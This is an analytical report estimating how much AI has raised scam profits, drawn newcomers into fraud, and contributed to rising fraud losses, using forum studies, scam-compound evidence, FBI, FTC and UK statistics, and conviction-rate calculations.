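A₀ and A₁ are the buyers' daily takings before and after the first payment, and B₀ and B₁ are the takings of similar operations over the same weeks. Suppose, with invented figures, that the buyers go from $3,000 a day to $4,800 and the others from $3,000 to $4,000. The effect is then $800 a day, or 20% more than the $4,000 the buyers would otherwise have made. Comparing the buyers' $4,800 with the median of $518 a day for all small scams on the blockchain would have suggested a ninefold advantage.

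Even this comparison could mislead if operations buy AI tools just as they are expanding for other reasons, such as opening a new building. Researchers could check whether the two groups had been growing at the same rate beforehand. A better test would use an event that took the tools away from some operations and not others, for reasons unrelated to their plans. The closure of Huione, a marketplace for scam services, does not qualify, because it also handled money laundering and its vendors carried on elsewhere. OpenAI's account bans come closer. If investigators could link a banned network to its wallets, they could see whether its revenue fell, and for how long.

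Burns Koven reports that since around 2022, romance-baiting scams have taken in noticeably less money during the week of the Chinese New Year holiday, presumably because many of the people who run them stop work. If AI takes over the conversations, this dip should shrink from year to year, unless it mainly reflects launderers or victims also being on holiday.

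## Who commits fraud, and whether AI has brought in newcomers

If AI makes scams more profitable, the extra money may go to people who already run them, or it may draw in people who would have earned a living another way. The difference matters because, as explained above, the police can stop one large business more easily than many beginners.

### The decision to join

By Becker's test, people commit fraud if it pays better than anything else they could do with the same time. Someone who has never done it faces two further costs, their own scruples and the effort of learning how. That person joins if:

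**Π > w + m + L / N**

- Π is the expected profit from one campaign, after cash-out and the expected penalty.
- w is what the person could earn lawfully in the same weeks.
- m is the moral cost, meaning the smallest sum that would overcome the person's reluctance to cheat people.
- L is the cost of learning the trade, including money lost on early failures.
- N is the number of campaigns the person expects to run.

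Suppose that an experienced fraudster and a beginner could each earn $3,000 lawfully in the weeks that the base campaign takes, and that both have a moral cost of $1,000. The beginner would also have to spend $4,000 on learning and plans to run only one campaign. The experienced fraudster has already paid for the learning and carries on for any profit above $4,000, while the beginner needs more than $8,000. AI could change this in several ways:

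| | Experienced fraudster's profit | Beginner's profit | Profit the beginner needs | Does the beginner join? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $6,000 | $6,000 | $8,000 | No |
| AI cuts the cost of learning to $1,000 | $6,000 | $6,000 | $5,000 | Yes |
| AI cuts everyone's cost per contact to half a cent | $10,500 | $10,500 | $8,000 | Yes |
| Only experienced fraudsters can use AI well, and they crowd the market | $6,000 | $1,500 | $8,000 | No |
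| AI cuts the beginner's lawful earnings to $500 | $6,000 | $6,000 | $5,500 | Yes |

In the crowded market, the conversion rate has fallen to 0.035%. Experienced fraudsters make up for this by paying only half a cent per contact, but a beginner still pays 5 cents. In that case, AI makes it harder for beginners to enter, even though it has made established fraudsters more productive.

A beginner who expects to run ten campaigns can spread the $4,000 cost of learning across them and needs only $4,400 from each, so would have joined before AI. The cost of learning mainly keeps out people who want to try fraud once or can't afford a slow start. If AI brings in newcomers by making fraud easier to learn, many of them will probably come from these two groups.

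Lawful earnings vary even more than skill. *A World of Deceit* (Amerhauser and Goodwin, 2026), a study for the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime, reports scam centres in prisons and pre-trial detention centres as well as in flats, villas, offices and guarded compounds. Prisoners give up almost no lawful income by running scams.

### Beginners on the cybercrime forums

The best evidence on whether AI has made cybercrime easier to learn comes from Hughes and colleagues, who searched the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre's collection of more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels. They looked for terms such as "LLM" and "GPT" and kept 97,895 discussion threads that began between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and December 2025.

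Two of the researchers read 3,203 threads closely. They drew 600 of these at random, half of them spread across topics. An AI model picked the other 2,603 as likely to concern "vibe coding", getting AI to write software from plain-language requests. About a fifth of the model's picks were irrelevant. Relying on them alone would also have distorted the picture, because the random threads included much more common uses of AI that the researchers had not told the model to look for. One of the two also read more than 20,000 other discussions to get to know the communities better.

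They found little sign that AI had helped beginners. Until late 2024, sellers advertised chatbots supposedly free of safety restrictions, and many forum members asked for free access. Hardly anyone described using one successfully to learn or to build a working tool. The apparent developers of one widely reported product eventually admitted that it was only an unrestricted ChatGPT.

People who could already program saved time with AI, mostly on ordinary code for their day jobs or hobbies. Beginners often could not tell which part of the code had failed, so they could not ask the AI for the right fix. They also had less need for new code, since experienced forum members sell ready-made scripts and give away older ones. New members came to the forums for company and status as much as for knowledge, and they did not want to get these from a chatbot.

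This is better evidence about hacking than about scams. Would-be hackers lack technical skill, while would-be scammers are more likely to lack a convincing manner or the victim's language, which AI can supply more easily. Hughes and colleagues did find real uptake of AI in work that consists of producing text and images, mainly social media bots, search spam and romance scams.

Search spammers fill websites with text that attracts visitors from search engines, then earn money from advertising. From 2024 they complained of falling revenue, which they blamed on chatbots and Google's AI summaries. Many responded by using AI to produce more pages, hoping to make up for earning less from each one. In romance scams, some scammers used AI to chat with more victims at once, while others used it to make a few conversations more convincing.

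These schemes mostly paid badly. Some brought in only a few hundred dollars a week and still needed hours of copying and editing. In 2023 one forum member, commenting on a company that had made money from an AI-generated "influencer", guessed that if 5,000 members tried to copy it, 4,995 would fail. That is only a guess, but it fits the general complaint about saturation, that a method stops paying once everybody knows it. Some members were trying to escape saturation by going back to handmade work, and they advised one another to advertise contact with a real person and charge more for it.

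### The forums since January 2026

Hughes and colleagues later extended their sample to July 2026, bringing it to 175,290 threads. If the two samples are comparable, the number of new threads mentioning AI rose from about 2,600 a month to about 11,000 a month. This is an increase in discussion of AI and doesn't directly measure how much fraud people commit with it. The researchers read only 575 threads closely for this period, so their account of 2026 is less reliable than that of earlier years.

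The main change was that forum members began using coding assistants, chiefly Anthropic's Claude, in large numbers from January, as ordinary software firms did. Members used them mostly to write the routine software that any business needs, legal or not. Beginners still complained that they could not get useful results without expertise. Many people announced projects they had finished with AI, then complained that they could not make money from them. Prices for software services fell, and some members who discussed their finances were doing low-paid manual work to supplement their income from fraud.

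These complaints suggest that AI had become necessary just to keep up, as it is for scammers in a crowded market who must adopt it or leave. They also concern lawful income. From mid-2025, forum members increasingly worried that AI would take programming jobs, and Hughes and colleagues think that layoffs could turn out to be the most important way AI affects cybercrime, by pushing skilled developers towards fraud. This is a forecast, as the study records anxiety about work and complaints about freelance income but does not count anyone who turned to fraud because they lost a job.

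The study's main limit is that it covers only forums anyone can join, which leaves out invitation-only groups, larger criminal organisations and scam compounds. People who have found a profitable method also have good reason not to post about it. Hughes and colleagues reply that a useful new technique normally leads to a trade in guides and services on the forums, and that they saw very little of this. That is a good argument about tools a beginner would have to buy or learn to use, but it is weaker for someone who needs only a phone, an ordinary chatbot and a story, because that person may never visit a forum.

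### What AI companies and the police see

AI companies can see some of the people whom the forums miss. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a scam network, apparently in Cambodia, that used AI to make its existing work more efficient and error-free. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes another Cambodian network, which posed as a dating agency for young men in Indonesia. Its staff typed some requests into ChatGPT themselves and left other work to an automated chatbot, a combination that OpenAI considered unusual.

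In July 2026, OpenAI described a Cambodian network that it had investigated after a tip from WhatsApp. The network ran investment, romance, gambling and police-impersonation scams at the same time. OpenAI thinks this is typical of organised groups, which use whatever story works. Cheap text is valuable to these groups partly because changing stories often gives them more to write.

In all of these cases, established groups became more productive. But AI companies are more likely to notice such groups than newcomers, because a network with many accounts leaves a pattern, while someone asking for a translated love letter looks like any other customer. Company reports are therefore good evidence that organised scammers use AI, but poor evidence that beginners do not.

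Beginners may also benefit from AI indirectly, by paying somebody more skilled. Anthropic (2025) described a romance-scam bot, a store for stolen payment cards and a service supplying synthetic identities, all of which used AI. Customers of such services don't have to learn how to build them. Lucente (2026), in *The Crime & Justice Quarterly*, published by the UN's crime research institute, writes more generally that organised crime increasingly works by selling services, which lowers barriers to entry and spreads AI tools among otherwise unconnected groups.

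The strongest recent claims about newcomers concern hacking. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, with scams and fraud as one of seven areas. According to CyberScoop's account of the report, AI has removed the skill advantage that state-sponsored hackers once had over lone criminals. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported in November 2026 that AI-assisted attacks had increased since September. The Cambridge forum study's sample ended before that increase, so the study is not evidence against it. However, the attacks were mainly intrusions into computer systems, and the increase could also have come from experienced attackers working faster.

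INTERPOL expects easy entry to help fraud grow, and says that low start-up costs make it attractive to people from a wide range of economic backgrounds. Yet it describes offenders as highly organised, skilled and adaptable, based on information from member countries and its own operational units. Both could be true if many people try fraud but only organised groups last long enough, or grow large enough, for police to study them. In that case, low barriers would produce many attempts but not necessarily many successful fraudsters.

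Lucente concludes that there is no systematic evidence on how widely criminals use AI or how much it helps them, because police and victim records are not set up to capture this. Court records might fill part of the gap. If many beginners were taking up fraud, the share of convicted fraudsters with no earlier record should rise, especially in scams that once took practice or a second language. Court records would show this only slowly, since convictions come long after the crimes, and they would miss anyone the police cannot reach.

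### How many people work in scam compounds

Many people who carry out scams never made the choice that the entry model describes. Traffickers lured them abroad with false job offers and forced them to work in scam compounds. The compound's operator makes the choice instead, comparing the revenue from each captive with the cost.

OHCHR's *A Wicked Problem* (2026), from the UN human rights office, cites estimates of at least 300,000 people from 66 countries in the scam workforce. It describes the problem as a Southeast Asian one and places 74% of compounds in the Mekong region. The 300,000 includes managers and people who came willingly, though it is often mistaken for the number of prisoners. UN Geneva (2026) accordingly describes them as people working in the operations. Lucente uses the figure both for everyone who works in the industry and for people whom traffickers forced into it.

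OHCHR says most of the workforce will have been deceived about the work, the conditions or both, which would be more than 150,000 of the 300,000 people. Someone who came willingly may also be unable to leave, since survivors said operators refused to let people go even after they had finished their contracts. OHCHR estimated earlier, in *Hundreds of thousands trafficked into online criminality in southeast Asia*, that 120,000 or more people in Myanmar and about 100,000 in Cambodia might be held and forced to run scams. The two estimates count different things, so the higher recent figure is not evidence of growth.

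### What captive labour costs

Forced labour is cheap for the operator but not free. Most survivors OHCHR interviewed had received some wages, but none received the full salary they had been promised, because of deductions for minor infractions and missed targets. The operator also pays for recruiters, food and housing, and for armed guards, police bribes and other means of holding people.

The sums that operators demanded from people who wanted to leave give a rough idea of what they had spent on each person. One survivor paid more than $3,000 and another was billed $4,500, supposedly for recruitment and living expenses. These bills were extortion and probably exceeded what the operator had spent. Ransom demands were much higher, at $30,000 in one case and reportedly as much as $100,000 in others.

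Operators expected far more than this in return. One Bangladeshi survivor had to sign a contract to make $200,000 in profit over 18 months. If he worked 16 hours a day, every day, which is within the range survivors described, that is about $23 an hour. The $4,500 bill would be about 2% of the $200,000. A Thai survivor's target was $9,500 a day, enough to reach $200,000 in three weeks. These are targets that operators enforced with beatings and fines, so they do not show what workers actually brought in. Compounds also sell workers to each other, partly through online marketplaces, and those prices would better measure a worker's value to operators.

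### Replacing workers or raising their output

AP's *Four days to make victims fall in love* (2026) gives a clear account of how AI changes this labour. It describes work records smuggled out by Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil, whom traffickers took from India to Myanmar. In one month, posing as a woman from Singapore, he used software built on American AI models to target about 50,000 people in at least 17 countries. On a typical shift he chatted with more than 100 people at once, and he had four days to make each of them fall in love.

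If he worked 16 hours a day, he approached a new person about every 35 seconds, so the software must have done much of the work. If holding him cost the operator $1,000 a month (an invented figure), each approach cost 2 cents, compared with the 3 or 4 cents that researchers paid for a personalised AI email. At $2,500 a month, each approach would have cost 5 cents, the same as in the base campaign. A captive with good software can therefore cost about as little per contact as software alone, at least while most contacts never lead to a long conversation.

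C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that worked with AP, examined two suites of such software. The suites translate among more than 100 languages, draft automatic replies, and let one scammer pass a victim to another. One includes a chatbot that can play an expert in a particular industry, which may allow people with little education to pose as specialists. Managers also get reports on staff performance and changes in victims' mood, which probably help them check whether workers are meeting quotas. All of these functions are meant for a compound that still has workers.

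According to AP, blockchain analysts at TRM Labs found that scammers who bought these tools had taken in tens of millions of dollars. Like the Chainalysis comparison of scams that paid AI vendors, this finding shows who buys the software but not how much it added to their takings.

AI could increase demand for forced labour by raising each worker's output. Suppose holding a person costs an operator $1,500 a month, and someone who speaks none of the victims' languages would bring in $1,000. The operator would lose money by trafficking that person. If translation software raises the takings to $2,500, the operator would gain $1,000 a month. OHCHR reports that criminals also use AI to search social media for people who seem short of money or unhappy at work, and then target them with false job offers.

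Demand for workers has a limit, because more workers with better software compete for the same fraud victims. But there is little sign yet that operators need fewer people. OHCHR says that operators quickly replace workers freed in raids. INTERPOL counted trafficking victims of 66 nationalities in early 2025 and nearly 80 by the end of the year. According to AP, satellite images show at least 25 new compounds deep inside Myanmar since a crackdown near the Thai border in autumn 2025. Some of these may replace compounds that closed, but operators who expected software to do the work soon would have less reason to build them.

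The replacement of captive workers by AI is therefore still a forecast, though a plausible one. In the week-long chat trial described above, an AI agent built trust at least as well as a person, and compound insiders told Gressel and colleagues that the main obstacle was cost, which falls as AI gets cheaper. But operators also profit from captives in ways that don't involve conversation, and software would have to make up for that income to replace them completely. Operators force some workers to hand over their bank accounts or open new ones, which they use to move stolen money, and they demand ransoms from the workers' families.

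## Whether fraud has risen, and how much of the rise AI explains

If AI has made scams cheaper or more persuasive, people should be losing more money than they would have lost without it. Americans reported losing twice as much in 2025 as in 2022, the year ChatGPT came out. But reported losses had been climbing at least as fast before then, and losses recorded by British banks have grown more slowly than prices since 2020.

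### Complaints, bank records and surveys

Complaint totals depend on how many victims contact an agency, so they can change when fraud does not. In December 2025 a new service, Report Fraud, replaced the national reporting centre for England and Wales. Direct reports were 15% higher in the year to June 2026 than the year before, and the ONS, Britain's statistics office, attributes some of the increase to the new system. Reports passed on by the banks' trade body rose 79%, mainly because more of its members took part.

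The FBI received about 860,000 complaints in 2024, but only about 256,000 of them involved a loss, according to Axios' *Scammers stole $16.6 billion from victims last year* (2025). Axios gives the average victim's loss as $19,372, which is total losses divided by all complaints. The average is about $65,000 if only complaints that involved a loss are counted.

Bank records are more complete for the payments they cover, because customers usually tell their bank when money goes missing. But banks count defrauded cards and accounts, so a thief who uses two of one person's cards creates two cases. They also count a scam in the period when they confirm it. According to UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026*, victims of investment and romance scams sometimes take years to realise what has happened, so many of the cases in the 2025 figures began before 2025.

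Surveys can reach victims who told nobody about the fraud. They are good at estimating how many people lose money but poor at estimating how much, as the 2006 survey described above showed.

### American losses since 2020

The longest American data series on fraud comes from complaints to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), and its loss totals are in the *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026).

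| Year | Complaints | Reported losses | Rise in losses on the previous year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 791,790 | $4.2 billion | |
| 2021 | About 847,000 | $6.9 billion | 64% |
| 2022 | About 801,000 | $10.3 billion | 49% |
| 2023 | About 880,000 | $12.5 billion | 21% |
| 2024 | 859,532 | $16.6 billion | 33% |
| 2025 | 1,008,597 | $20.9 billion | 26% |

Losses grew by an average of 57% a year from 2020 to 2022 and 27% a year from 2022 to 2025. The pandemic probably inflated the earlier rate, since people were doing more online, but losses had also grown by about 30% a year from 2015 to 2020. In dollars, losses rose by about $3 billion a year in the first period and $3.5 billion a year in the second. Neither calculation shows a sharp acceleration after ChatGPT's release.

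The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, received about 3 million fraud reports in 2025, up from 2.6 million, and consumers reported losing $15.9 billion, according to Crowdfund Insider's *US FTC Reports $15.9 Billion in Consumer Fraud Losses in Past Year* (2026). The FTC and FBI totals cannot be added because the FTC's database includes reports from other government agencies.

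Both agencies recorded much larger losses in 2024 without receiving more reports. Losses reported to the FTC rose by 25% while the number of reports stayed level. Among people who reported a fraud, the share who had lost money rose from 27% to 38%. The Daily Hodl (2026) quotes FTC testimony that reported losses have risen by nearly 430% since 2020, largely because many more people report losing $100,000 or more.

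In the base campaign, cheaper contacts add victims without making each one lose more. But until 2024 the American rise came mostly from larger individual losses, which fits long investment scams better than mass messaging. Complaints to the FBI rose by 17% in 2025, but complaints about phishing and spoofing, which cheap text should have multiplied, fell from about 299,000 in 2023 to 192,000 in 2025. People may have stopped reporting such messages, so the fall is weak evidence that fewer are arriving.

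### What Gallup's survey adds

Gallup surveyed 5,173 American adults by web and mail in January and February 2026, using a panel it recruits by random sampling. It defined a scam as being deceived into losing money, which leaves out most identity theft and card fraud. Six percent said they had been scammed in 2025, and another 4% said it had happened to someone else in their household. The base campaign's median loss of $500 and mean loss of $5,578 come from this survey.

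The mean covers everyone in these households. To estimate national losses, Gallup used only the respondents' own scams, which had a lower mean:

**5.8% × 267.2 million adults × $4,371 = about $68 billion**

The 95% confidence interval for national losses runs from $33 billion to $114 billion. It is wide because only about 300 people in the sample had been scammed themselves. If we ignore the survey's weights, one more victim with a loss of $500,000 would have raised the national estimate by roughly $25 billion. Gallup has published only one year of estimates on this basis, so the survey cannot show whether losses are rising.

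The survey does show that complaints can give a misleading picture of who is scammed. People aged 60 and over account for 37% of the losses reported to the FBI and about two-thirds of the increase in 2025. But *Scam Victims Report Billions Lost and Harm to Mental Health* (Malek Ash, 2026) reports from the same survey that adults of all ages were about equally likely to be scammed. Older victims probably lose more, and may also complain more often.

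### Britain and Australia

Britain has both a large crime survey and detailed bank records. The Crime Survey for England and Wales, which interviews people face to face about the previous 12 months, estimated 4.5 million fraud incidents in the year to June 2026. That was 11% more than a year earlier and 34% more than in the year to March 2017, when comparable figures begin.

Fraud did not rise steadily. The ONS estimate was 3.4 million for 2017, 3.2 million for the year to March 2024 and 4.2 million a year later. There are no estimates for the years to March 2021 and March 2022 because the pandemic stopped the interviews. The timing of the jump is consistent with an AI effect, but the latest rise came from bank and credit account fraud, which usually means somebody using another person's card or account details.

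Bank records also show a rise in card fraud, from 2.7 million cases in 2023 to 3.4 million in 2024 and 3.8 million in 2025, according to UK Finance. Card losses hardly changed in 2025 because the average case has become smaller. Criminals often trick customers into giving up the one-time passcodes that protect online payments. AI might help with that, but the records do not show how often it does.

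British losses across all types of fraud rose 4% in 2025 to £1.28 billion, and the number of cases rose 11% to 4.06 million. Losses were £1.20 billion in 2020, but prices rose by roughly a quarter between 2020 and 2025, so losses fell in real terms.

While card fraud fell, losses from authorised push payment fraud, in which the victim is tricked into sending the money, rose by 19% to £576 million. Cases rose by only 7%. UK Finance blamed AI for giving criminals a "lower barrier for entry", according to City AM's *Fraud losses surge as scammers use AI to manipulate victims* (2026). But losses were higher in 2021, at £583 million, before ChatGPT was released.

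Whether fraud has recently risen or fallen depends on what is counted. An independent evaluation for the payments regulator found that losses fell after October 2024, when banks had to start reimbursing victims, and Regulation Tomorrow's *Payment fraud falls by 73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* (2026) reports a fall of £73 million. UK Finance's figures may differ partly because they cover more kinds of payment and account than the regulator's rules do.

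Australia is a useful comparison because its National Anti-Scam Centre combines reports from several bodies, including banks. Reported losses fell from A$3.1 billion in 2022 to A$2.0 billion in 2024, although scammers in Australia and abroad could use the same AI tools. Better prevention may have hidden an effect of AI, but the fall shows that the spread of AI is not enough by itself to make national losses rise.

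### Where the largest totals come from

The best-known totals are much larger than any of these, and they rest on assumptions that matter a great deal.

INTERPOL cites worldwide losses of $442 billion. It probably took the number from the Global Anti-Scam Alliance, an industry-backed group that published the same total in 2025 after surveying 46,000 adults in 42 markets. If so, the number has the same weakness as Gallup's estimate. UK Finance's report cites another estimate, from the financial-crime software company Nasdaq Verafin, that consumers lost £430 billion, or roughly $570 billion, in 2025. The difference between the two estimates is larger than the total losses any national agency has recorded.

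The American figure of $148.2 billion comes from the Consumer Federation of America's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). It is about 7.1 times the losses reported to the FBI, which amounts to assuming that about 14% of losses reach the Bureau. The Federation's other estimates use the same ratio:

- Cryptocurrency fraud goes from $11.4 billion to $80.7 billion.
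- AI-enabled fraud goes from $893 million to $6.3 billion.

The estimate's 25.8% rise since 2024 therefore only repeats the rise in the FBI's figures and adds no evidence about the trend. The method also assumes that every kind of victim underreports equally. Gallup found that people who lose more are more likely to report it, so a multiplier based on the average victim exaggerates the large losses that dominate the total. Even without business email fraud, which Gallup did not try to measure, the estimate is above the top of Gallup's range. The Federation describes the $6.3 billion as "another" $6.3 billion, but the $148.2 billion already includes it.

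### Causes that have nothing to do with AI

Cryptocurrency is the largest alternative to AI as an explanation for the rise in American fraud losses. Complaints that mention it accounted for $11.4 billion of losses in 2025, over half of the FBI total, and for nearly half of that year's increase. A victim can send cryptocurrency abroad in minutes, and no bank can reverse the payment. That raises the share of the stolen money a fraudster can keep, whether or not AI wrote the messages.

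Scam compounds are another possible explanation for the rise in fraud. The FBI attributes most cryptocurrency investment fraud, which cost Americans $7.2 billion in 2025, to compounds in Southeast Asia. Many of these were running before ChatGPT was released, so they could have produced much of the growth without generative AI.

Scammers also have better ways of finding people and taking payment. Reported losses to scams that started on social media were eight times higher in 2025 than in 2020, according to the FTC's *Reported losses to scams on social media eight times higher* (2026). Britain's open banking system lets customers pay straight from their bank accounts. Banks told Open Banking Limited that fraud there was growing roughly in line with the number of payments (*Open Banking Payments and Fraud Monitor June edition 2026*, 2026). If so, each payment is about as risky as before.

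Inflation explains little of the rise in reported fraud losses in the United States, where prices rose by about a quarter between 2020 and 2025 while losses rose fivefold. In Britain, inflation accounts for the whole increase in total bank fraud losses.

These causes are hard to separate from AI because they work together. About three-quarters of the losses in FBI complaints that mention AI also involved cryptocurrency, so the same losses could be evidence that AI or cryptocurrency drove the rise.

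### How well victims can recognise AI

The FBI counted AI separately for the first time in 2025. It received 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI (2.2% of all complaints), with losses of $893 million (4.3% of all losses). In Gallup's survey, respondents said 12% of scams included AI or a deepfake, with a margin of error of about five points.

Both figures could be far too low, because nobody can reliably tell a message that ChatGPT wrote or translated from one a person wrote, and victims don't see when AI has sorted a target list or drafted a script. In the week-long chat experiment described above, nearly all the volunteers who wondered whether their AI partner was human concluded that it was. The FBI says that many investment victims don't realise how far AI was involved.

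These figures could also be too high, since the FBI's label only requires a complaint to contain "a reference to artificial intelligence". A victim who paid for a fake "AI trading robot" would be counted even if the scammers didn't use AI. This matters because investment fraud makes up $632 million of the $893 million. Victims may also mistake a bad phone line or a good impressionist for a deepfake. Gallup's respondents were sometimes describing a scam on another member of their household, which they may not have seen.

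Complaints that mention AI have an average loss of about $40,000, twice the average for all complaints to the FBI, mostly because a larger share of them concern investments. Excluding investment complaints, the average is about $14,500 for those that mention AI and $13,100 overall. These averages don't suggest that AI greatly increases the loss per victim, though they depend on the same unreliable label.

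### Whether the most exposed frauds grew fastest

Comparing kinds of fraud, as suggested above, avoids asking victims about AI. Losses should have risen fastest where AI helps most, in frauds that depend on impersonation or long conversations. The FBI publishes comparable losses by type for 2023 to 2025:

| Type of fraud | Losses in 2023 | Losses in 2025 | Change | Share of 2025 losses mentioning AI |
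|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | $4.57 billion | $8.65 billion | +89% | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | $2.95 billion | $3.05 billion | +3% | 1.0% |
| Tech support | $0.92 billion | $2.13 billion | +131% | 0.9% |
| Romance and confidence | $0.65 billion | $0.93 billion | +42% | 2.0% |
| Government impersonation | $0.39 billion | $0.80 billion | +102% | 0.9% |
| Credit card and cheque | $0.17 billion | $0.28 billion | +63% | 0.6% |
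| Fake jobs | $0.07 billion | $0.36 billion | +417% | 3.5% |
| All complaints | $12.5 billion | $20.9 billion | +67% | 4.3% |

Investment and fake-job scams support the AI explanation, since both grew quickly and their victims mention AI most often. Business email compromise, in which a fraudster poses as a boss or supplier to redirect a payment, is strong evidence against it. AI can write the emails and clone the boss's voice, yet losses rose by only 3% in two years, less than inflation. Romance scams grew more slowly than the total. Credit card and cheque fraud, which needs little conversation, grew about as fast as the total.

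The FTC's figures show a similar result over a longer period. Losses to impostor scams nearly tripled between 2020 and 2025, while losses to fraud of all kinds rose more than fivefold (FTC, 2026).

In Britain, losses to scammers posing as the police or a bank fell in 2025 to their lowest level since 2020, and losses to scammers posing as a chief executive fell to their lowest since 2021. Losses to investment and romance scams were the highest on record. Banks now check that the name on an account matches the intended payee, which catches many impostors but not an investment firm that the victim already trusts. The differences between types of scam may therefore reflect how well banks' defences work against each type rather than how much AI helps scammers.

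The evidence on forged identities is also mixed. Cifas, a British fraud-prevention body, recorded more than 220,000 cases in the first half of 2026, the most for any first half-year. Identity fraud rose by 9%, but "false identity" filings fell by 35%, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Fraud Cases Hit Record High in 2026* (2026). Cifas remains worried about synthetic identities. A forgery good enough to pass the checks would not be filed, so filings could have fallen because there were fewer forgeries or because the forgeries got better.

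### How much of the rise AI could explain

To say how much AI has added, one has to guess what would have happened without it. American losses can support very different answers depending on the guess:

| Assumed path of FBI losses after 2022 without AI | Losses in 2025 | Left for AI and other new causes |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of 30% a year, as in 2015–2020 | $22.6 billion | Nothing |
| The same dollar increase each year as in 2020–2022 | $19.5 billion | $1.4 billion |
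| Growth in line with prices only | $11.3 billion | $9.6 billion |

The last row is the least plausible, because it assumes that cryptocurrency, social media and scam compounds would have stopped adding to losses in 2022. But the first row doesn't prove that AI had no effect. Without AI, growth might have slowed sharply as scammers started to run out of victims.

The other approach starts from the scams themselves. Even when a scammer uses AI, most of the money might have been stolen anyway. AI's share of losses is:

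**s = a × (1 − 1/g)**

Here a is the share of losses that come from scams using AI, and g is the factor by which AI multiplies those scams' takings. If AI doubles a scam's takings, g is 2 and half of the takings are due to AI.

Suppose that scams using AI cause 4.3% of losses, as in the FBI's figures, and that AI raises their takings by half, the low end of its effect on clicks in the German email test. AI would then account for 1.4% of losses. Using Gallup's 12% instead of 4.3% gives 4%. If scams using AI cause 80% of losses, which is possible given how common ChatGPT is in the compounds, AI would account for 27%, or 7% if it raises takings by only 10%. These estimates assume that the extra money does not come out of what other scammers would have taken, so they overstate AI's effect in a crowded market.

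No agency measures either a or g, and the labels on complaints cannot substitute for them. At most, the figures show that victims noticed or suspected AI in a minority of American scams in 2025, probably fewer than one in five, and that reported losses have not grown faster since ChatGPT's release than before it. AI may well have caused some of the rise in investment scams. The national figures give no support to the claim that it caused most of the rise in fraud, but they are too crude to rule out an effect of several billion dollars a year.

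## How likely a fraudster is to be caught

The 1% chance of punishment in the base campaign is an invented figure. A chance of 3.25% would cancel the gain from cheaper contacts, so it matters how the real chance compares. Published statistics allow a rough estimate. Punishment follows only if a case gets through several steps, so the probability is a product:

**p = reported × investigated × identified × within reach × charged × convicted**

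Each term is the share of cases that pass one step, out of those that passed the step before. Doubling any term doubles p, which is possible for a term of 4% but not for one of 82%.

### Reports to banks and reports to the police

Most scam victims tell someone, usually a company. In Gallup's survey, victims reported 79% of scams to at least one organisation. Banks received reports of 55% of scams, payment apps 25%, state or local police 18%, and the FTC or federal law enforcement only 13%. Federal reporting rose with the size of the loss, from 3% for losses under $125 to 11% for losses of $125 to $1,999 and 20% for anything larger. The shares by loss size are rough, because only 59 people in the sample described a scam that had reached the federal authorities. When the victim told nobody, 75% of respondents said one reason was that a report would not get the money back, and 58% said the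 victim was unsure where to report it.

Even if each victim has a 3% chance of reporting, a campaign with 50 victims has a 78% chance of producing at least one report (1 − 0.97⁵⁰). The chance of two or more, which an investigator needs to see a pattern, is 44%. The victims in the base campaign lose $500 each, so the 11% rate fits them better. At that rate the authorities would receive five or six reports on average, and the chance of none is 0.3%.

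The number of reports also depends on how a campaign divides its takings:

| How a campaign takes $25,000 | Share of victims who tell federal authorities | Expected reports |
|---|---|---|
| 500 victims lose $50 each | 3% | 15 |
| 50 victims lose $500 each | 11% | 5.5 |
| One victim loses $25,000 | 20% | 0.2 |

Cheap contacts make the first row more practical for fraudsters. It produces the most reports, but a $50 loss gives an investigator little reason to open a case. Local police see little of the pattern. If 18% of the 50 victims in the base campaign went to their local police, nine forces might each hold one complaint about $500. Somebody would have to put those reports together and then act on them.

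### From a fraud to a conviction in England and Wales

England and Wales have figures for most of the steps. Until December 2025, the National Fraud Intelligence Bureau, part of the City of London Police, collected reports from the public and two industry bodies, grouped those that seemed to involve the same suspects, and sent the promising ones to local forces. The figures below start with the ONS survey estimate of 4.2 million frauds against individuals. The numbers of referrals, suspects and charges come from *Crime outcomes in England and Wales 2024 to 2025*, a bulletin from the Home Office (the interior ministry), and the conviction rate comes from its *Fraud Strategy 2026 to 2029* (2026).

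| Step, year to March 2025 | Figure | Share that pass | Left out of 10,000 frauds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud happens | 4.2 million | | 10,000 |
| Police database records it | 1,225,778 | 29% | 2,919 |
| Bureau refers it to a force | 50,715 | 4.1% | 121 |
| Police identify a suspect | 28,249 of 42,847 closed cases | 66% | 80 |
| Police charge the suspect | 5,530 of those 28,249 | 20% | 16 |
| Court convicts | Five-year average | 82% | 13 |

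On these figures, about one fraud in 780 leads to a conviction, but the estimate is crude. The database includes frauds against businesses, which the survey leaves out, so the 29% is too high. The 28,249 is an upper limit, since it counts every closed case that the police did not mark as lacking a suspect. Police had also often received the cases they closed that year in earlier years. Dividing the 5,530 charges by 4.2 million frauds avoids this last problem and gives 11 convictions per 10,000 instead of 13.

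Referral is by far the weakest stage. Referrals doubled in a year, mainly because of one very large case sent to London's Metropolitan Police. In the rest of the country, they rose by only 14%. The Bureau had also changed its criteria to favour cases with better prospects, and the share that forces closed without a suspect fell from 39% to 29%. Charges rose by 49%, though a few big investigations may account for some of that, since the City of London Police closed 2,610 cases, up from 375 the year before.

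Police often identify a suspect without bringing charges. They dropped 13,026 cases for lack of evidence even though they had a suspect and the victim's support. That is more than twice the number of cases in which they brought charges. In another 5,458 cases, they had a suspect but the victim had withdrawn support.

Fraud carries little risk compared with other crimes. Charges amounted to 0.45% of recorded frauds, while 6.3% of other crimes with a victim led to a charge in the same year. The rate for those other crimes has since risen to 7.3%, according to the Home Office's *Crime outcomes in England and Wales 2025 to 2026* (2026). That edition has no fraud figures because the police were still moving their records to the Report Fraud service.

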